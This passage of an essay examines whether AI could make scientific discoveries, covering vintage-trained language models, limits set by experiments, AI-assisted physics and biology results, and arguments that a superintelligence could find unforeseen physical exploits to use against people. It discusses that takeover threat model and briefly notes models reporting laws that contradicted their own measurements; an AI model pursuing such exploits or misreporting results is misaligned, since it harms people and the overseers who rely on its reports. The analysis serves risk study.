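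Later physics could have reached the model by two other routes. The judge knew modern physics, so its scores could have taught the model to prefer answers that sound like quantum theory. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, add that Hla's model learned conversation from answers that modern language models had written freely. One could check by giving the model a false observation, for example that brighter light gives each electron more energy. If it still answered that light comes in packets, it would be repeating something it had picked up in training.

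### Larger models and leaking texts

Two larger vintage models followed in 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In June, Luo and colleagues released TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on a collection of 54 billion tokens that ends in 1913. Neither group reports an attempt to rediscover physics. They mainly tested the models' factual recall, their language ability, and whether they lacked information about later events.

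Levine and colleagues gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable the wording was according to the model. The improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also tested whether talkie could learn from a few examples to write programs in Python, a language invented decades after its texts end. Its correct programs were either single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

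Luo and colleagues compared several vintage models on school science questions and on historical events from before each model's cutoff. To count as recalling an event, a model had to give the right year and add some correct information.

| Model | Parameters | Texts end | Hard school science questions correct | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 24% | 6% |
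| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 28% | 6% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 4 billion | 2025 | 52% | not tested |

The science questions are multiple-choice, usually with four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. Hla's model did no better than that, so its failure to derive relativity is almost no evidence about whether a more capable model could.

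A vintage test is also worthless if the answer has leaked into the texts. Old books can carry modern introductions and footnotes, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues asked the models about events after their cutoffs, and the models showed knowledge of fewer than 1 per cent of those events. This is weak evidence against leakage, because the models also recalled little of what they were meant to have learned. TypewriterLM could have been trained on text about many later events and still be unable to answer questions about them.

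Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date periodicals. The catalogue may record the year a series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter for 1913 if its series began early enough. This is especially worrying for physics, because scientific journals tend to run for a long time. The *Philosophical Magazine*, for example, began in 1798 and was publishing papers on relativity and quantum theory in the 1920s.

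*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to answer as though it were 1911, though much easier than training one only on older texts, doesn't reliably remove what the model learned about later events. The talkie team planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in summer 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest vintage models, and no larger successor seems to have taken an Einstein test.

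### Can a language model invent an axiom?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that larger language models would fail as well. He uses an old distinction between deduction (working out what follows from given rules), induction (finding a general pattern in many cases) and abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising). Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction. He accepts that a modern one could plausibly derive general relativity if given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915.

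Zahavy thinks the model couldn't have come up with those assumptions. Nobody can deduce them, because the deduction starts from them. Induction wouldn't help either, because there was too little data to suggest them. Newton's theory fitted almost every observation, and astronomers had blamed its one known failure, in Mercury's orbit, on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy argues that Einstein arrived at the assumptions by imagining physical experiences, such as standing in a lift that accelerates through empty space. A language model has only words, so he proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable.

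The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* narrows the claim. Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease, but he denies that they can invent a cause nobody has yet put into words.

A reasoner can also learn that something is wrong from a contradiction between two theories, which weakens the argument about missing errors. Zahavy himself thinks an AI could notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. By 1911, Newton's instantaneous gravity similarly conflicted with special relativity, in which no influence can travel faster than light. A model that looked for inconsistencies would have had a good reason to seek a new theory of gravity, even if every measurement had agreed with Newton. Zahavy answers that you can find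 a contradiction without knowing which new axioms will resolve it. The model would still have to search for those axioms, but he expects machines to be good at parts of that search, such as finding and removing a mistaken assumption.

His argument about the body relies heavily on Einstein's own account of how he thought. Even if that account is accurate, it shows how one person reached the idea, and there may be other ways. Someone can describe the lift in a few sentences, and books from before 1907 describe falling and weight in great detail. *LLMs Can't Jump and They Shouldn't Have To*, a blog post, points out that Einstein spent seven years at the Swiss patent office, where he read applications for devices that synchronised distant clocks. Historians disagree about how much these applications contributed to special relativity, but a vintage model could read them too. The post still concludes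 that Zahavy is probably right about the limit, and suggests that people make the leap while machines read the literature and check the results.

Results from 2026 count against the broader claim that AI can only rearrange what people have already thought. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI model that disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It also cites Anthropic's model Fable, which found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about equations built from polynomials. People had to work backwards from this construction to understand why it worked. Zahavy limits his claim to the physical sciences, so these results don't refute it. People had also already stated both problems. NewsNowGR similarly considers OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the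 Navier–Stokes problem a huge milestone but not a pass on the Einstein test.

Shalyt and colleagues agree that something is missing, but they think it is the ability to judge which new ideas deserve years of work. Coming up with ideas is, in their view, the easy part. They see no fundamental limit on AI creativity, but as of July 2026 they knew of no case in which an AI had successfully introduced a new physical principle or invented a new mathematical framework. Training also pushes language models towards a field's consensus, whereas Einstein pursued relativity for a decade.

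Researchers could test these two views by asking a good vintage model the same open question thousands of times. If the equivalence principle never appeared, that would support Zahavy's view. If it appeared but the model didn't single it out from many worse ideas, that would support Shalyt and colleagues. Hla's fragments would fit the second view if we could be sure they didn't come from the prompts or the judge.

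Altered-physics tests can't show whether a model trained only on older texts could reach later physics, because none of them required a concept that was missing from the training data. In DiscoverPhysics, the leading models overlooked the dark matter even though it was a known explanation.

### Small models, poor data or a real limit?

The vintage models may have done badly because they are too small, because they were trained on too little text or on text of poor quality, or because language models can't make this kind of discovery at all.

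Size matters, since talkie does much better than the smaller vintage models and its programming improves slowly as the model grows. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can answer as people would have between 1831 and 1930. Measured by the probability given to the right answers, talkie beat modern models, including one with 72 billion parameters. But when the models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text couldn't compete with commercial ones. talkie seems to have learned a lot from its training text that it can't yet use.

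But the data matter at least as much. Qwen3-4B has less than a third of talkie's parameters and still got far more of the science questions right. For a cleaner comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, though removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Scanning errors are part of the problem. For a given amount of computation, a model trained on old texts transcribed by ordinary scanning software achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70 per cent.

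For physics, the choice of texts may be an even bigger handicap. All three vintage models learned mainly or entirely from English, but Planck and Einstein published mostly in German, and the 1900 paper in which Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita set out the mathematics that general relativity needs was in French. Papers from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, make up 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's collection, and nearly all the rest comes from general library books. Translations and better scans would help, but the supply of old texts is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, far behind the models of late 2026.

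To show a real limit, researchers would need a model that can do every step of discovery except come up with the new assumptions. They could give a vintage model Einstein's assumptions and see whether it can derive the bending of starlight. If it can't, researchers can't conclude anything about abduction from its failure to think of the assumptions by itself. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) takes a similar approach with modern models, dividing discovery into four steps and testing each one separately. The vintage models of 2026 are so weak in other ways that their failures can't yet count as evidence for Zahavy's limit.

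An agent might not need a new axiom to find a physical exploit. Shalyt and colleagues distinguish new devices and applications from new principles, and AI has already made discoveries of the first kind. Levine and colleagues suggest testing vintage models on inventions too, such as xerography, the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942. A photocopier charges a plate with static electricity and shines an image of the page onto it. The charge drains away where light falls, and powder sticks to the parts that are still charged. Physicists had known since 1873 that light makes selenium conduct electricity better, and they had known about static electricity for far longer, so talkie's texts could easily contain both facts. Levine and colleagues don't report asking the model to combine them.

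## How far can more thinking replace experiments?

Chester Carlson got the idea for xerography by reading physics in the New York Public Library, but he still had to make it work. He and an assistant, Otto Kornei, produced their first image in October 1938 on a zinc plate coated with sulphur, and the first successful office copier appeared 21 years later. A machine could do Carlson's reading in minutes. The time it would save after that depends on how much of the remaining work was thinking rather than testing and building.

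### The arithmetic of waiting

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. It gives the example of a shopper who spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 0.2 hours, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours instead of 3, which is 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would make it only three times faster. Computer designers know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

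$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here S is the overall speed-up, p is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that share gets. For the shopper, p is 2/3 and s is 10.

Now suppose a research project takes 700 days. The researchers spend 420 days thinking and 280 days waiting for 20 experiments, which take 14 days each and run one after another. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast does the same thinking in 0.42 days. Each row of the table adds one more improvement to those above it.

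| Improvement | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 1 |
| Thinking is 1,000 times faster | 280.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 experiments are enough instead of 20 | 70.4 | 9.9 |
| Each experiment takes 2 days instead of 14 | 10.4 | 67 |
| All 5 experiments run at once | 2.4 | 289 |

Thinking a million times faster instead of a thousand would save less than half a day in any row. The speedup depends almost entirely on the experiments, and the speedup in the last row is possible only if no experiment depends on another's result. If the 280 days were a single experiment, such as checking whether mice stay healthy for nine months on a new drug, the project could never be more than 2.5 times faster.

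### Six ways to save experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways in which better thinking could reduce the waiting. The simplest is to notice that earlier observations already contain the answer. The makers of the Hubble Space Telescope could have discovered this way that its main mirror was the wrong shape. Two cruder instruments had indicated the error, but the team trusted a more precise instrument, which had a lens 1.3 millimetres out of place. They learned of the mistake only after the 1990 launch, when the telescope's pictures were blurred. This approach fails when nobody has recorded the relevant fact, such as how much phosphorus is in a particular piece of silicon.

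An agent can also look for a faster test that is just as reliable. To find out whether a component will last ten years, engineers often heat it, because heat speeds up the chemical reactions that wear it out. The speed-up between temperatures T₁ and T₂ is

$$\exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_1}-\frac{1}{T_2}\right)\right]$$

where E_a is the energy needed to start the reaction and k is Boltzmann's constant. If E_a is 0.7 electronvolts, going from 25 °C to 85 °C speeds up the reaction about 96 times, so 38 days in the oven stand for ten years of use. But if the reaction that actually destroys the component has an E_a of 0.4 electronvolts, the same 38 days stand for less than a year and a half. The shortcut works only if the engineers already know how the component fails.

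Many quick, unreliable tests can sometimes replace a slow, reliable one. If a test gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, the majority result of 131 such tests is right about 99 per cent of the time, provided their errors are independent. But errors are often correlated. For example, if there is a 10 per cent chance that mice respond to a drug in the opposite way to people, no number of mouse trials can make researchers more than 90 per cent sure of its effect on people.

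Combining several tests in one also saves time, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose that at most one of seven compounds kills a certain bacterium. A chemist can find it by testing three mixtures, the first containing compounds 4, 5, 6 and 7, the second 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third 1, 3, 5 and 7. If only the first and third mixtures kill the bacterium, compound 5 must be responsible. But if the assumption is wrong and compounds 1 and 4 both kill it, the results are the same. The chemist can notice this ambiguity by thinking more, but needs a fourth test to settle which explanation is right.

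The supplement's most ambitious suggestion is to build apparatus that runs experiments faster. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one by one, an AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make them all, or one that responds to instructions sent by radio. The AI would first have to develop these bacteria, which would probably take experiments too, but better apparatus can still save a great deal of time. Improved equipment helped the Human Genome Project do most of its mapping in the last two years and finish two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, although the scientists still had to measure the genome because nobody could have deduced it.

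Finally, an agent can skip a test by building something that works whichever answer is right. For example, a GPS test satellite launched in 1977 had a relativity correction for its clock that engineers could switch on from the ground. (Yudkowsky and Soares say, incorrectly, that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one corrected and one not.) The engineers left the correction off for about 20 days and found that the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, where Einstein's theory predicted 446.5. Without the correction, the clock would have gained about 38 microseconds a day, the time light takes to travel 11 kilometres. The engineers had prepared for both possibilities, but they still used a measurement to choose between them. Preparing for every possibility also quickly becomes impractical, because ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers. And it doesn't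 help if the truth is something the designer never considered.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the number of experiments people run today partly depends on how much time and money each one takes. Programmers test constantly because a test takes almost none of either, whereas the designers of space probes think much harder before they launch. This is a good reason not to assume that people today run only as many experiments as they need. But probe designers still run physical tests before launch, such as shaking the spacecraft on vibrating tables and freezing it in vacuum chambers.

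### Mercury and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity. The theory predicts that the point where a planet comes closest to the sun moves forward on each orbit by an angle of

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{a(1-e^2)c^2}$$

where M is the sun's mass, a is half the length of the orbit, and e measures how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury this is about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, which gives the 43 arcseconds that astronomers had been unable to explain for decades. The formula contains nothing that Einstein could have adjusted to fit them.

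This measurement could already rule out some theories. An earlier version of Einstein's theory, from 1913, gave only 18 arcseconds, which was one of his reasons for abandoning it. A rival theory by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström gave about 7 arcseconds in the wrong direction. But supporters of Newton could blame dust near the sun, as the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger did in 1906, and choose the amount of dust to fit. Suppose the dust theory allowed any shift from 0 to 100 arcseconds with equal probability, and astronomers knew the true shift to within 5 either way. The dust theory would then have had about a one in ten chance of matching, and Mercury's orbit would favour Einstein by about ten to one. Someone who began by thinking dust a hundred times more plausible than curved space would still have preferred dust.

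Astronomers used the eclipse of May 1919 to measure how much starlight bends near the sun, an effect that this dust couldn't explain. Nordström's theory predicted no bending, a Newtonian calculation gave 0.87 arcseconds, and Einstein's theory gave 1.75. The best photographs, from Sobral in Brazil, gave 1.98, with an even chance that the true figure lay within 0.12 of that. Photographs from the island of Príncipe gave 1.61, with the same kind of margin at 0.30. If the errors were purely random, the Príncipe result alone would favour Einstein over Newton by only about four to one, and the Sobral result would favour him by about a hundred million to one. The second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the errors may not have been purely random. Another instrument at Sobral gave 0.93, close to Newton's value, and the astronomers set it aside because the sun's heat seemed to have distorted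 its mirror. Measurements at later eclipses made the case for Einstein's theory much more secure.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the 1919 eclipse test of general relativity took eight years but held up no real progress. The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. He completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the test. In 1914 the astronomer Erwin Freundlich travelled to Crimea to check the 1911 prediction during an eclipse, but war broke out and the Russians interned him. An accurate measurement would have contradicted the prediction. Einstein corrected it by the end of 1915 without any eclipse data, which shows how much a good theorist can do by thinking. But anyone who had trusted his reasoning enough in 1914 to skip the test would have used the wrong number.

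The supplement also points out that a civilisation with spaceflight could test the theory in less than a day by putting clocks on satellites. But this test would reveal less than the eclipse did. Nordström's theory predicts practically the same effect on the clocks, so they couldn't show which theory was right.

### Does it matter when the data came in?

Bayes' rule does not depend on when an observation was made, so Yudkowsky and Soares regard the demand for new observations as a crutch for a civilisation whose scientists suffer from hindsight bias and sometimes cheat. But the physicist Hontas Farmer argued in Science 2.0 in November 2026 that explaining a known result carries less weight than predicting a new one, even though Farmer considers the explanation of Mercury's orbit a very good "postdiction" because nothing was tuned to fit it.

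Farmer's concern is more serious for AI. If a model produces a theory that matches a known observation, Farmer would ask whether the observation was in its training data, whether the developers had used it to improve the model, and how many theories they tried before publishing one. The number of theories matters because, if each wrong one has a 1 per cent chance of matching by luck, about ten in 1,000 will match. Publishing a single prediction before anyone takes the measurement rules out this kind of selection.

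An agent that has kept an honest count of its attempts can allow for them when it judges a theory, so it may have good reason to believe the theory before it can convince anyone else. But it would need to be more careful than some current models. In the altered-physics tests, several models submitted laws that contradicted their own measurements.

### A theory of quantum gravity with nothing to measure

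A recent attempt at a fundamental theory shows what happens when calculation becomes easier but collecting data doesn't. Physicists have no accepted quantum theory of gravity. When they treat gravity as small quantum ripples in a fixed spacetime, their more precise calculations produce infinities that the usual methods can't remove. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposes a solution. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that he works at OpenAI, though the paper lists his affiliation as Stanford University. He developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens.

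The theory starts from a region between two events, bounded by the light spreading out from the first and the light converging on the second. Chandrasekaran solves the equations that restrict gravity on this boundary, turns the remaining quantities into quantum ones, and joins such regions together to cover a larger spacetime. He then checks the theory in several ways. A calculation of how two gravitons (the supposed particles of gravity) appear and disappear gives a finite answer where the usual approximation gives an infinite one. The theory also gives the entropy of a large black hole, a measure of how many internal states it can have, as

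$$S \approx s + \frac{106}{45}\ln s, \qquad s = \frac{A}{4G\hbar}$$

where A is the area of the black hole's horizon and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, in units where the speed of light is 1. The first term is the standard formula of Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking, and the second agrees with an earlier calculation by Ashoke Sen.

These checks compare the theory with other theories. For a black hole as heavy as the sun, s is about 10⁷⁷ and the second term adds about 418. Nobody has measured even the first term. Any serious rival also has to reproduce the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, so reproducing it does little to favour this theory. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that the theory describes gravity without matter and so far predicts nothing measurable.

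Some physicists doubt that the theory works even on paper. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London accepts the classical part but argues that the paper assumes much of what it needs to prove. The paper takes as an axiom that the quantum theory has the central symmetry of general relativity. He says its argument that a region has a finite number of independent states relies on an assumption equivalent to the conclusion. Oppenheim had Claude agents list 21 known obstacles to this kind of theory. They found that the paper solved one, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and did not mention the other seven. He hasn't checked every detail of their work, and Xataka points out that he supports a rival theory.

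The mathematician Peter Woit was harsher in the comments under *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, where he called the paper "worthless slop", mainly because he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity come to nothing. That track record is a sensible way to decide what to read, but it doesn't identify an error in the paper. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri said that the paper contains work that would once have taken years and now probably takes months.

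More thinking could settle Oppenheim's objections, because they concern whether the mathematics is consistent. AI is already good at much of the work involved. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of a set of unpublished theoretical problems that each take a leading physicist about a day. But Oppenheim and Woit point out that physics has no equivalent of Lean, the program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. And even a consistent theory might not describe our universe. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at about 10²⁸ electronvolts, roughly 10¹⁷ times the energies in Carroll's argument about everyday matter, so a direct test is far out of reach.

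Farmer suggests using AI to identify affordable experiments or astronomical observations that could distinguish between the candidate theories. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably approve, since they expect more intelligent agents to choose better experiments. An agent looking for physical exploits has less need of such a theory, because effects at these energies are unlikely to matter inside an ordinary machine.

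### What else limits the returns to intelligence?

Amodei names five factors in *Machines of Loving Grace* that can stop extra intelligence from helping. The outside world moves at its own speed, so even a very intelligent researcher has to wait for cells to divide. Sometimes the necessary data don't exist. Some systems are chaotic, and a more intelligent agent can predict them only slightly further ahead. People also impose constraints through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Finally, the laws of physics make some things impossible, such as travelling faster than light.

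Amodei thinks an intelligent agent can find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. He expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in about a decade, five to ten times the normal speed. By Amdahl's law, if thinking took no time, this would mean that 10 to 20 per cent of the time biologists now spend is unavoidable. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably expect the share to be smaller. Nobody has measured it, and the number of experiments human biologists need is a poor guide to how many a much better reasoner would need.

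Tom Reed is more sceptical. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), which he admits is bombastic, he argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that most skills can only be practised in the real world. Programmers have left billions of lines of code for AI to learn from, but records of most other work only describe it. Reed compares learning from these descriptions to learning chess from commentary instead of games.

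Reed considers three replies. The first is that better algorithms could learn from less data. He answers that this doesn't help if there are no relevant data at all. The second is that an AI could practise in simulations. Reed objects that it couldn't tell whether success in a simulation meant success outside it. He gives the example of a popular programming test, on which human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He adds that nobody can simulate what customers will want, because that information doesn't exist until they choose. The third reply is that an AI could leave the data centre as a beginner and learn very quickly. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a fast learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

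Reed's argument about customers is much stronger than his argument about physics. Customers' preferences change, but the laws governing electrons don't, so an AI can practise in a simulation based on known laws wherever the approximations are good. In the catapult puzzles, a Claude model learned far more from simulated trials than from reasoning alone. Mathematics, programming and simulated worlds may also offer enough variety to develop an AI that learns quickly, though nobody has shown this. Reed's view fits practical skills better. Books explain how a crystal radio works, but Hare still spent hours getting his to receive anything, and few people write down everything they learn from working with their hands in a laboratory.

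### Proteins and enzymes in 2026

Two results from 2026 show how far AI can get with existing data before somebody has to run a test. In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task normally done by specialised biology models. The proteins were meant to attach to chosen targets, as many drugs do. Laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs found signs of attachment to all five targets. Specialised models had helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs worked, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature.

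That rate is far higher than chance. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak estimated that about one in 10¹¹ random proteins would attach to ATP, a small molecule that carries energy in cells. The comparison is rough because the targets were different, but it suggests that the models' existing knowledge reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of billions. Much of that knowledge came from decades of laboratory work on proteins.

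About 89 per cent of the designs still failed, and the models could not predict which ones. This is a minor problem for a single protein, because a laboratory that tests 26 designs at once has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. It would matter much more for a machine that needed five such proteins, because all five would have to work, as with the parts of the 50-part molecular machine. If the chances were independent, all five would work at the first attempt about once in 62,000 tries, but someone who could test the parts separately would need only about nine designs for each on average, or 45 in all. Even a protein that attaches to its target may do nothing useful there.

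Anthropic's result relied more directly on old data. In September it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, which bacteria use against viruses and people use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to an earlier New York Times report, Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. Until someone resolves this, the result is better evidence that the databases contained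 something worth finding than that Claude found it without help.

As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. CRISPR's function was also unknown for years. Researchers noticed its odd repeated sequences in 1987 but took 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool, and Amodei cites this as a discovery that people could have made much sooner. But part of the delay came from a lack of data. In 2005, several groups found that some of the DNA between the repeats matched virus sequences in databases, and suggested that CRISPR was a defence. They could do this only because other people had sequenced enough viruses. Two years later, researchers at the food company Danisco tested the idea by exposing yoghurt bacteria to viruses. The survivors had added pieces of the viruses' DNA to their own, and when the researchers removed those pieces, the bacteria lost their resistance.

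## How much of the catastrophic-risk argument depends on unforeseen physical exploits?

CRISPR became a tool that anyone can read about. People who worry about AI have another kind of discovery in mind, one that an agent makes first and uses against everyone else. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence would know, or could find, facts about nature that people lack.
2. Some of these facts would allow effects that people can't foresee.
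3. So a list of the dangers people know about doesn't limit what the superintelligence could do.

A superintelligence would very likely find new facts, since people find them every year. People disagree about how soon it could find them and how few experiments it would need. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says it is also very unclear whether AI systems will understand many things that people don't, or will understand much the same things and think faster.

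Experts have failed to foresee large effects in matter they were working with. When the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954, its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It yielded 15, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Some people also refuse to believe in an effect that others have already worked out. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, insisted during the Second World War that the atomic bomb would never go off. The physicist Michael Nielsen partly defends him in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), because it sounds absurd to someone who knows no nuclear physics that two inert lumps of material, each small enough to carry, could destroy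 a city.

A list of known dangers is therefore probably incomplete, but we can't infer from this how bad the missing items are. The eleventh-century householder's list of ways to cool a room left out the air conditioner, and the omission was harmless. A catastrophe from an unlisted effect requires the effect to be large enough and an agent to have both the means and a reason to produce it.

The reason to worry about unforeseen exploits comes from a separate argument about goals. *The problem* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, accepts that nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would do. It argues that this is no reason for optimism, because most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. If developers can give it good goals, its knowledge of unforeseen exploits is much less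 worrying, at least while people who would misuse the superintelligence don't control it.

### What known law forbids

If the known laws of physics are right, some limits hold however intelligent the agent is, and Carroll gives good reasons to trust those laws in everyday conditions. These limits still leave a surprising amount of room for physical exploits.

No machine can release more energy than it takes in or already holds, but energy is cheap. A one-kiloton explosion releases about 4.2 trillion joules, and that much electricity costs about $58,000 at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. Nielsen rounds this to $50,000 and concludes that the energy isn't what makes nuclear weapons expensive.

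No signal can travel faster than light either. That would seriously handicap an agent spread across the solar system, but light could cover the distance to the far side of the Earth in less than a tenth of a second.

Erasing information also has a minimum cost. At temperature T, erasing one bit must release at least

$$E_{\min} = kT\ln 2 \approx 3\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

of heat at room temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI data centres use, draws about 700 watts and does roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which comes to 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules each. Even if every calculation erased 1,000 bits, the chip would be using over 200,000 times the minimum.

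The same law does rule out some feats. Suppose a 256-bit key protects a file, and a computer erases one bit for every key it tries. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys would take about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, more than the sun gives off in 10²² years. (A computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid this energy use, but it would still have far too many keys to try.) An intruder could still trick someone into revealing the key, or exploit a fault in the machine that stores it, and the law prevents neither.

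Physicists can sometimes rule out an effect completely. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. But the designers of Castle Bravo had relied on a calculation too. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at q. If the chance of a serious flaw in the calculation is f, and the chance of disaster given such a flaw is r, the total is

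$$P = (1-f)\,q + f\,r$$

If q is one in a billion and f and r are each one in a thousand, P is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Bostrom raises the same worry about calculations used to argue that particle accelerators can't destroy the Earth. He considers such a disaster extremely unlikely, but thinks that if one happened, a hidden flaw in the analysis would be a more likely explanation than bad luck.

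### Recipes for ruin

The laws of physics allow great harm, so it matters whether nature contains cheap, easy ways to cause it that nobody has discovered. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) calls these "recipes for ruin". They would be simple, inexpensive instructions that a person or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity, and none is known today.

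Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and at governing itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of its economic output for over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

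Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would have drawn attention to the secret, and nobody could have confiscated all the glass. If ten million people could make such a bomb and only one in a million wanted to use it, ten cities would be at risk. Real nuclear bombs need material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

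Some of the vulnerabilities on Bostrom's list could arise from technology that everyone understands, without any unexpected discovery about nature. Examples are weapons that strongly reward whoever strikes first, and pollution that does little harm when one person causes it but ruins the world when billions do.

Nielsen imagines a planet to show that a recipe for ruin could go unnoticed. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so one hot enough spark could start a blaze that spread from grain to grain across the planet. The danger would seem ridiculous to the inhabitants until they learned a good deal of chemistry, after which almost anyone could start the fire.

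The fact that no accident has set off such a catastrophe in the Earth's history is good evidence that lightning and sparks can't, but Nielsen points out that it is much weaker evidence about arrangements of matter that almost never occur by chance. Even Thompson's small corner of a chip had far more possible configurations than random events could produce in billions of years. An agent that understood the material could go straight to the promising configurations.

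### Can anyone estimate how many there are?

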